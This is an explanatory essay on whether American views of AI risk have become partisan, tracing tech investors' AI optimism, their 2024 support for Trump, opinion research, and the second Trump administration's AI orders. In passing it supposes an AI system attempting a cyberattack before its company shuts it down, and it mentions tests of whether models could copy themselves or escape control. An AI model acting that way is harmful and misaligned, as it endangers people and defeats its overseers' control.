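# AI optimism and the American tech right: has AI risk become a party issue?

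## What does it mean for a view of AI risk to follow party lines?

Since 2023, a group of American technology investors and founders has combined support for Donald Trump with a set of views about artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI to bring very large benefits and think its severe dangers are unlikely or manageable, a view called AI optimism. They also dismiss warnings about those dangers and oppose most rules on AI. These views and support for Trump together make up *the package*. The *tech right* is the wider circle of technology investors, founders and officials who back Trump or the Republican Party and want light regulation of AI. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, judged that the accelerationists, who want AI built and spread as fast as possible with few or no legal restraints, had more power over the White House's AI policy than any other faction.

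*AI risk* means the chance that AI causes serious harm. The harms range from job losses and cyberattacks to loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction, and a person may fear some of them but not others. Americans may judge these chances by looking at the evidence or by following their party. Which they do may differ among the investors and officials who shape policy, the politicians who run for office, and ordinary voters.

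Both the federal government and the states can make laws on AI. A president can also act without Congress by executive order, a directive to federal agencies that a later president can withdraw. Joe Biden, the Democrat who held office between Trump's two terms, issued such an order on AI in October 2023. It included new standards for safety and security and provisions to protect citizens and workers, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Its best-known provision required companies training the most powerful models to notify the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. Congress could not agree on a comprehensive AI law, while states passed laws of their own. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Fourteen of the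 2023 bills became law. A federal rule can override state laws, which American lawyers call preemption.

### A question of fact that marks a side

Whether AI will help someone build a biological weapon, or slip out of its operators' control, is a question of fact. It is hard to answer because it concerns the future, but the answer does not depend on how anybody votes. Deciding whether the government should regulate AI requires both an estimate of the danger and a judgment about how much danger is worth accepting, and at whose expense. The estimate still affects policy a good deal. Hausenloy observed that among the officials who see AI mainly as a contest with China, those who fear the technology itself lean towards holding China back, while those who do not lean towards speeding America up.

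Other factual questions have already become marks of party allegiance in the United States. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, pointed out that Democrats and Republicans argue less fiercely about voluntary prayer in public schools, which is a matter of values, than about whether letting citizens carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the murder rate. They also divide over whether humans are heating the planet. The evidence on guns has nothing to do with the evidence on climate, yet a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to the other.

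### Why separate opinions travel together

Converse (1964) gave the classic account of such clusters in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. He called what holds a person's opinions together "constraint" and defined it in measurable terms as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security, the federal pension scheme, probably also opposed steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint has a second meaning, the probability that a person who revises one belief will feel obliged to revise another.

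Logic explains surprisingly little of why political opinions go together. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget balance, yet the Americans who favoured more welfare services in Converse's day tended to be the ones most insistent on tax cuts. Converse put more weight on social causes. A tiny number of people combine ideas into persuasive "packages" and spread them, and their audience comes to see the combinations as natural. Most people learn which ideas go together, but far fewer learn why. The combinations also change over time. The temperance movement seemed at home on the small-town Republican right by the 1960s, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

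*Bundling* happens when political leaders or groups join separate positions, so that a person who accepts one is expected to accept the rest. Parts of the tech right's package do support one another, since anyone who thinks AI is harmless has less reason to want rules for it. But these positions give much less reason to support a particular presidential candidate. Elon Musk's politics, for example, would have been a poor guide to his view of AI risk. He was close to Trump early in Trump's second term, but put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10–20%, as Hausenloy reports.

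Converse expected politicians' views on different issues to be tightly linked and voters' views to be loosely linked, and he warned against inferring the voters' pattern from the politicians'. Voters have since become more consistent. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) found, in a 2008 survey of registered voters, that among the quarter who knew most about politics, 63% of those who wanted American troops out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted the troops to stay. The pattern was weaker among less informed voters, so views that clearly go together in Washington may still be loosely linked, or not linked at all, among the public.

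### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

The *party gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question. *Sorting* means that people's opinions increasingly match their party, whether they change their opinions or their party. *Polarization* means that opinions move towards the extremes. Newspapers tend to call all three polarization. Levendusky (2009) argued in *The Partisan Sort* that American voters responded to the widening split between their leaders mostly by sorting, while only a small minority became more extreme. On abortion, for example, he told The Penn Gazette that Democrats generally support a right to it and Republicans generally oppose one, but most people in both parties are fairly close to the middle.

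An invented example shows why the difference matters for AI. In a group of 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats, 300 people in each party worry about AI, so there is no party gap. Then one of two things happens.

| Invented example | Worried Republicans | Worried Democrats | Party gap | Worried people in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0 points | 600 of 1,000 |
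| 100 worried Republicans stop worrying | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 20 points | 500 of 1,000 |
| 100 worried Republicans become Democrats, and 100 unworried Democrats become Republicans | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 40 points | 600 of 1,000 |

The gap is larger in the case where nobody changed their mind about AI, but total worry falls only in the case where Republicans stopped worrying. A reader of polls therefore has to look at the national figure as well as the gap. Even together, the two figures can mislead. If 100 Republicans stopped worrying while 100 Democrats started, 40% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats would again be worried, 600 people in total, just as if people had swapped parties. Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people again, can distinguish these cases. The example also cannot show polarization, because it counts people only as worried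 or not and doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

In surveys that reinterview the same people over time, people have usually changed their opinions and kept their party. The *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009) follows Americans whose self-description as liberal or conservative came into line with their party between 1994 and 1996. Of these, 75% had changed their self-description, 9% had changed party, and 16% had changed both. Because this finding concerns broad political labels in the 1990s, it gives only a starting presumption for views on AI.

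### Four possible causes of a party gap

The parties' supporters could differ on AI risk because people follow their leaders, change party, hold different values, or differ in how much they trust whoever governs. More than one of these can be true at once.

Leaders influence opinion through *party cues*, signals about what members of their party think or should think. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalysed four cases with panel data and found that publicity about an issue teaches some people where their party or candidate stands, and that these people then often adopt that position. His later book, *Follow the Leader?* (2012), found that voters rarely switch to the politician who agrees with them on policy, and often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. This can happen very fast. In 1971 the Republican president Richard Nixon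 suddenly imposed wage and price controls, a major departure from his administration's policy. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, recounts that support for controls among Republicans in a survey of political activists under way at the time rose from 37% to 82% virtually overnight.

Voters also influence politicians. Zaller came to think that his earlier work had understated how much politicians choose their cues by guessing what voters will want at the next election. Agreement between a senator and the senator's voters on AI therefore does not show who persuaded whom.

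People change party over an issue when the issue matters more to them than the party does. Converse described a voter who likes both a party and its policy, then sees the party reverse that policy. The voter can give up either one, and gives up whichever is less central to their beliefs. Abortion is the best-documented American case. In research that Zaller summarizes, well-informed partisans who did not care much about abortion adopted their party's position, while some who cared a great deal switched parties. AI would have to matter to people in a similar way to move many of them between parties.

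People who accept the same facts can still disagree about AI risk because their values differ. Two people may agree that AI will probably eliminate many office jobs, but one may see this as a disaster and the other as an ordinary downside of progress. A poll that asks whether they are "concerned" will record a difference even though their forecasts are identical. Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys of county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's likely harms and benefits, but differed much more over regulation.

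Trust in whoever governs matters because the danger from AI depends partly on how well the authorities handle it. If a gap between the parties comes from this trust, it should shrink or reverse when the White House changes hands. Worry about the federal budget deficit has reversed in this way. In 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely to call the deficit an important problem, and in 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were. Zaller, who reports these figures, takes them as a sign that voters follow party cues, but distrust of the other party's president would explain them about equally well.

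### How a group can colour the evidence

None of these causes quite explains how a person can read a sound report on AI and come away unmoved. Kahan's work addresses that. His benchmark is Bayes' rule, which describes how somebody who cares only about the truth should revise a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman puts the odds of a major AI-run cyberattack in the next five years at 1 to 4, or 20%. She then reads a report that would be three times as probable if such an attack were coming than if it were not. Her odds should triple to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

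Now suppose that her friends and her party treat fear of AI as a sign of belonging to the other side. In Kahan's model, she unconsciously weighs the report by whether its conclusion suits her group. She finds reasons to doubt the author, gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1, and stays at 20%. Kahan and his colleagues observed this kind of bias in an experiment on climate change. They showed people a scientist with impressive credentials and varied the position he took. People were more likely to call him an expert when he agreed with their own side.

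In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Kahan calls this habit *identity-protective cognition*, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to the beliefs that prevail in one's group. He does not regard it as stupidity, because it may serve the individual quite well. One citizen's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate, but it can lose that citizen friends. Skill at reasoning does not protect against the habit either. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), he reported that the subjects who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to reason this way.

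Identity-protective cognition resembles confirmation bias, the habit of weighing new evidence by what one already believes, but the two differ when a group changes its position. We would expect someone protecting their group identity to start weighing the same evidence differently, and someone with only confirmation bias to keep weighing it as before.

Some people may answer poll questions to show loyalty rather than to report their beliefs, which is called *expressive responding*. A party supporter might tell a pollster that AI is perfectly safe because that is what other supporters say. Lenz's evidence gives some reason to suspect this, because partisans who adopted their leader's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they voted. Zaller asks whether such opinions are "just lip service to party norms", but also notes that the evidence covers few cases and short periods. Poll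 results don't distinguish loyal answers from sincere ones, so what people do about AI, at work or when they vote, is a partial check on what they tell pollsters.

### What judgment by evidence would predict

If people judge AI risk by evidence, Republicans and Democrats should move in the same direction after the same event. They can start with different levels of concern and move by different amounts, since different values can keep them apart throughout. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) gives this idea its name. Experiments that vary the party cue and the evidence separately can test the idea more strictly than polls.

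An early case comes from the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' study, who were surveyed before and after the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Both surveys came before Biden's order. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. The share of all officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. This is what shared learning from an event would look like, although the researchers could not rule out other influences in those months.

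When leaders of both parties send the same message, their followers can move in the same direction without weighing any evidence. Nixon's price controls won praise across the political spectrum, and the public as a whole became about 10 points more favourable to them. People can also move in opposite directions when both sides are reasoning from the evidence. If an AI company catches one of its systems attempting a cyberattack and shuts it down, a person who doubts that companies can control their systems may take the attempt as a warning, while a person who trusts the safeguards may take the shutdown as proof that they work.

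The best evidence of whether voters follow party cues on AI risk comes from events that the public in both parties can see but that party leaders describe in opposite ways. If worry about a particular harm then rises among both Republicans and Democrats, following the leader cannot explain the rise. If each party's voters move towards their own leader's description, and the best-informed voters move furthest, party cues are the more likely explanation.

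## How did technology investors come to join AI optimism to support for Trump?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. Between October 2023 and July 2024, they went from describing their outlook as non-political to endorsing Trump. They published a text at almost every step, and these texts show that their AI optimism and opposition to AI rules came before their support for Trump.

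### From a manifesto to an endorsement

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. By July he was often in Washington talking to policymakers about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the American government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, but that the same official would talk very differently once China came up.

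Andreessen (2023) extended his argument to technology as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, in which he said he believed in accelerationism. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and that causing such deaths by slowing AI down would be "a form of murder". He also claimed that a campaign against technology had demoralized society for sixty years, under names including "existential risk" (the danger that humanity dies out or never recovers from a catastrophe), "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" (the industry's term for policing harmful content).

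Marc Andreessen backed no party in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and wrote that its followers included people on the left and on the right. The next day, Meyer (2023) argued in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* that the manifesto was political. Biden signed his AI order two weeks after the manifesto appeared, so the order cannot have caused Andreessen's opposition to slowing AI down.

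On 14 December 2023, Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023) that the firm would fund political candidates for the first time. He described its leaders as "non-partisan, one issue voters" whose issue was technology. He accepted that AI should operate within the law, but he opposed rules on the mathematics, research methods or amount of computation behind it. Biden's order used the amount of computation to decide which models developers had to report. That same month, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). He therefore shared the firm's opposition to the order seven months before its founders backed him.

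The alliance became public in the summer of 2024. In June David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who later became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, held a fundraising dinner for Trump in San Francisco that reportedly raised about $12 million. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for technology startups. They promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party".

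Three days later the Republican National Committee approved a platform in which the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place the party wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. The party had also changed its tone towards the technology industry, as the Washington Examiner noticed. Trump's first administration had fought the largest technology companies over competition and speech.

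Elon Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz also endorsed him on 16 July, in a podcast episode titled *Trump Vs. Biden*. They planned to give his campaign a significant sum as well, according to a person familiar with their plans cited in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024).

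The endorsement came only eleven days after the promise to ignore party. The two are consistent, because single-issue voters can back whichever candidate they think is better on that issue. But a president also has positions on everything else. The *Little Tech Agenda*, for example, called for more high-skilled immigration, which fit awkwardly with the views of the populist right, the nationalist and socially conservative wing of Trump's coalition.

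### What else came with AI

AI was one of three main reasons the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave for endorsing Trump, but it was not the leading one. According to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024), Andreessen called a proposed tax "the final straw". Biden's Treasury Department wanted people worth more than $100 million to pay a 25% tax on unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. A founder whose shares rose in value from $200 million to $300 million in a year would owe $25 million in cash without having received any.

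Andreessen expected that founders would have to repeatedly sell parts of their companies to pay the tax. He argued that talented people would take well-paid jobs at Google instead of starting companies, and that venture capital would end. However, the Treasury's plan allowed people with mostly hard-to-sell assets to defer the tax on those assets in return for an extra charge later.

Cryptocurrency was another of the three reasons. The firm had invested heavily in it, and the founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, of trying to crush the industry by pursuing companies case by case. Biden had also vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' cryptocurrency, even though some leading Senate Democrats had voted for it. The Defiant reported that the Republicans promised in their platform to defend Bitcoin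 mining and Americans' right to hold their own digital assets. Hetzner noted that the founders didn't mention what the industry had done to attract regulators' attention, above all the criminal fraud at the exchange FTX.

In the *Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz added that regulators were pressing banks to drop startups the regulators disliked and stopping large companies from buying startups. Such sales are one of the main ways venture investors get their money back. They also complained that the government favoured established contractors when buying for defence and intelligence, and they wanted new companies to build weapons systems that use AI.

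Many on the tech right were also angry about content moderation and diversity policies. Neither appears in the *Little Tech Agenda*, but Andreessen had named "speech control and thought control" among his enemies in his manifesto, and Trump had linked Biden's order to censorship from the beginning. The order dealt with civil rights as well as safety, and Defense One (2024) reported that it had already led to a rule on how nondiscrimination requirements apply to AI in health programmes. A Republican who objected to speech controls or diversity policies could therefore oppose the order without having any view on whether AI is dangerous.

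### The meetings with Biden's officials

After the election, Andreessen gave AI more weight in explaining his support for Trump. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that meetings with government officials in May had left him "very scared" and had played a key part in his endorsement, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described young staff members as radicalized and left the meetings believing that they wanted the government to control AI.

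Andreessen had told part of this story in the July podcast. He and Horowitz had objected that regulating the technology itself, and not just its uses, might mean banning areas of mathematics. By his account, they were told that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He also warned that Biden's order would create a cartel, an "OPEC of AI".

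The evidence for the quotation is the investors' own account. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, called the suggestion that there was a plan to favour a few large AI companies a conspiracy theory, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Altman is not a neutral witness, since his company would have benefited from such a plan.

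The order itself is a better check, since its reporting rule did not limit who in the United States could build a model. Biden also left office without classifying any of the mathematics behind AI. An official may still have said what Andreessen remembers, and may have meant only that the government had the power to do such things. As for the cartel, paperwork does burden small companies more than large ones, but the reporting rule covered only models trained with more computation than any known model had used when Biden signed the order. Very few startups could have afforded to train one.

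### What technology founders thought in 2017

Hostility to regulation was common in the industry long before anyone linked it to support for Trump. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed founders and chief executives listed on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, in the last week of February 2017, a month after Trump first took office. They approached a random sample of 4,245, of whom 691 (16%) answered, and left out 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the respondents were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public.

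The entrepreneurs were overwhelmingly Democratic. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% had supported Trump. Some 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, 83% wanted to raise taxes on people making more than $1 million a year, and 96% supported same-sex marriage. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Their views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors.

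The researchers also asked people which of four combinations came closest to their own view:

| Closest to own view | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly; tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Do not regulate tightly; tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
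| Regulate tightly; do not tax the wealthy for social programmes | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Self-interest could explain why technology entrepreneurs dislike regulation, so the researchers tested whether they also disliked it in other industries. They asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's increases were fair and 96% thought the florists' were. Most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists' increases were unfair.

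Another experiment gave a more mixed result. Entrepreneurs were more likely to agree that regulation "does more harm than good" when the question named the technology industry, and less likely when it named banks or drug companies. But naming the technology industry increased hostility to regulation at least as much among Democratic donors, most of whom had no stake in technology. The researchers then surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students there, most of whom did not yet have a business to protect, were less favourable to regulation than biology students.

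The survey covered founders and chief executives, not the investors who fund them, and it asked about drones and self-driving cars but not about AI risk. It helps explain why Silicon Valley was later receptive to opposition to AI rules. It cannot explain support for Trump, because people with these views had preferred Clinton to him by more than eight to one.

### Money, ideology, grievance or a different view of AI?

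Long-held ideology is also a weak explanation for the shift to Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz had probably distrusted regulation for years, but Horowitz gave money only to Democrats for decades, according to Arc. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is what the government did or proposed on taxes, cryptocurrency, acquisitions and AI.

All of those policies threatened the firm's income. Soon after Horowitz's statement of December 2023, a piece in Tech Policy Press argued bluntly that the political project of techno-optimism was to keep the gains of venture capital almost untaxed and the companies it invests in almost unregulated. The complaints in the *Little Tech Agenda* fit this argument well, as does Andreessen's remark about the final straw. But other venture capitalists faced the same tax and supported the Democrats.

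Financial interest can also pull investors in different directions on AI. Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, is a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that has invested in the AI company Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it, and Hoffman publicly defended the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. An investor may have a stake in a startup that rules would burden or in a company that supports some rules, so financial interest is a better guide to which AI rules an investor will want than to which party the investor will choose.

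The investors' grievances are hard to separate from their financial interests, because they resented the same policies that cost them money. One test is whether they object when a friendly government adopts a policy they had condemned. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* applied this test to Andreessen and Horowitz in 2026, after Trump's administration had begun deciding which models companies could release. The two had attacked Biden for supposedly holding back large models, but now they were silent. Techdirt concluded that their real motive had been access and power.

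Public silence is weak evidence, though, because people with access can complain in private. Others on the tech right did object in public. When the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of a model in June 2026, Sacks warned that the country was abandoning the approach Trump had promised "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The charge that AI policy was only a pretext therefore does not fit him.

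Disagreement about AI itself is the remaining possible explanation. Nine months before he endorsed Trump, Andreessen published his view that fears of AI are unwarranted, so unlike many of the voters in Lenz's studies, he did not take his view from Trump as a party cue. It may still have suited his investments, and the dates don't show whether he reached it by weighing the evidence. In the reported parts of the endorsement podcast, when he and Horowitz discussed AI, they focused on who would control the industry and whether America would beat China, and did not dwell on whether AI could escape human control.

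The most plausible account combines these causes. Biden's policies threatened the income of investors who already disliked regulation and had come to feel that the government was against them. Their AI optimism made one of those policies look especially foolish to them. But AI optimism was a poor predictor of how other people in the industry would vote.

### Musk and the investors who stayed with the Democrats

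Like Andreessen, Musk backed Trump, but he took AI risk far more seriously. Six weeks after endorsing Trump, he wrote on X that it was a tough call, but California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and test whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths. It would have covered Musk's own AI company, xAI.

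Party and choice of presidential candidate were poor guides to who supported the bill. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote it. Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed it in September 2024.

Some AI optimists stayed with the Democrats. Biden withdrew from the race five days after the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, and a group called VCs for Kamala formed to support his replacement, Kamala Harris. Her supporters included Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who expects AI to create great abundance. They could support her and remain optimistic about AI. In their platform, the Democrats called for rules to catch up with the pace of innovation, but Harris also promised at their convention that America, not China, would win the contest over AI, as GZERO Media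 reported.

### How much of the industry moved?

The day after the podcast, Sacks posted a list of technology figures who backed Trump. Fortune (2024) printed at least seventeen names, including Musk, Andreessen, Horowitz and Peter Thiel. The list shows that prominent technology figures backed Trump, but it is weaker evidence that they were new supporters, since Thiel and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, had already supported him in 2016. The brothers Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run a cryptocurrency exchange, and the cryptocurrency investors Kyle Samani and Tushar Jain had reasons to back him that had little to do with AI.

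Broockman and colleagues found that both ordinary employees of technology companies and the richest technology entrepreneurs had for years donated more to Democrats than to Republicans, and that their donations to Democrats had grown enormously. In 2024 the employees mostly continued to favour Democrats. Federal campaign filings show that people working at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft gave Harris's campaign many times what they gave Trump's.

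The money at the top did shift, largely because of Musk, who spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, according to federal filings. The industry's political spending seems to have swung sharply to the right, but few people in the industry moved with it beyond a small group of very wealthy and prominent investors and founders.

Andreessen Horowitz's political spending helped both parties. Puck reported that the firm had given $22 million to Fairshake, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Chris Lehane, a Democratic strategist, had helped create Fairshake to defeat opponents of cryptocurrency, and it went on to support both Democrats and Republicans. In October 2024, less than three months after endorsing Trump, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate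 to groups supporting Harris, whom they had known for years.

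## What did the second Trump administration do with the package?

Trump gave responsibility for AI policy largely to technology investors and people who had worked for them. In December 2024 he chose David Sacks, who had raised money for him in San Francisco, as special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a job journalists call "AI czar". Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. Four other officials had similar ties.

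| Official | Tie to technology investors | Post in the administration |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | Special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Joined as senior White House policy adviser on AI |
| Michael Kratsios | Former chief of staff to Peter Thiel at Thiel's investment firm | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
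| JD Vance | Worked for one of Thiel's firms, then ran his own with money from Thiel and Andreessen | Vice president |
| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring |

Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of government work in 12 months. He said he had used those days, Reuters reported in *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. The tech advisory council he was named to co-chair also includes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Sacks was still advising Trump on AI in October 2026, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so he seems to have kept his access despite losing a title.

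### The orders of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump kept his promise to cancel Biden's AI order. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) revoked it along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda. It was 59th on the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In his opening statement, Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason that concerned AI. New presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders in batches, so the list alone doesn't prove much. Still, a Republican who read only that statement would have learned that Biden's AI order belonged with his diversity and climate policies, but nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

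The main duty that disappeared was the reporting rule for the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden's order, published by GovInfo, required companies to describe their training plans and how they protected these models from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, manipulate events, or copy itself.

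Three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) replaced Biden's aims with a federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy. The only fault he mentioned in AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

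### Vance in Paris

Vance presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that this did not mean abandoning every safety concern.

Much of the speech was about other disputes. Vance criticized European rules on online content and data as a burden on American companies, and warned foreign governments against tightening control over those companies. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not be used for censorship. He added that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

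That last question is fair, but answering it reveals little about the danger, because a rule can protect a company from competitors and also prevent a real harm. The speech gave listeners several reasons to distrust the people who warn about AI risk, but hardly any evidence about whether they are right. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain's Labour government also refused, so the position was not purely right-wing.

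Kratsios took up the complaint about foreign control in September 2025, when he told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to exercise centralized control over AI.

### A safety institute without "safety" in its name

Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulations had for too long been used "under the guise of national security".

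Despite its new name, the centre kept much of its work from the Biden years. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to test models for national security dangers, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the institute and then to the centre, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

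### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 proposals by Fox Business' count. It wanted private companies "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and claimed that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It proposed faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI, and suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. It also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's standard guide to managing the risks of AI.

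But the plan also addressed AI risk. It acknowledged that even developers do not fully understand how the most advanced models work, and called for research on interpreting and controlling them. It called for the renamed centre to test whether leading models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also proposed requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, so that nobody could easily obtain the genes of a dangerous virus. Biden had ordered a very similar funding condition in 2023.

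These recommendations did not legally bind any AI company, but they show that officials could treat some severe dangers as real while Vance and others publicly mocked the word "safety". Officials took weapons and cyberattacks most seriously, and Republicans already regard protecting against both as the government's job.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allowed federal agencies to buy language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models gave truthful answers and did not favour ideological positions. Trump singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to avoid. Agencies were to write these conditions into their contracts, and a company that broke them might have to pay to replace its system.

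The order left companies free to sell any model they liked to private customers. Still, a president who had promised to free AI companies from the government was now making a demand about how models should behave. The administration's opposition to AI rules had exceptions, including one for a dispute Republicans already cared about.

### The order against state laws

Trump also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and supporters of a ban tried again that autumn. An early draft of an executive order leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it as Congress again failed to pass a ban, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White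 House, 2025), on 11 December.

Fox Business described the order as preempting state rules, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Trump used more indirect means:

- He told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate business in other states.
- He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose part of their federal money for broadband, as far as federal law allows.
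- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that pass no conflicting AI law or promise not to enforce one.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state standards.
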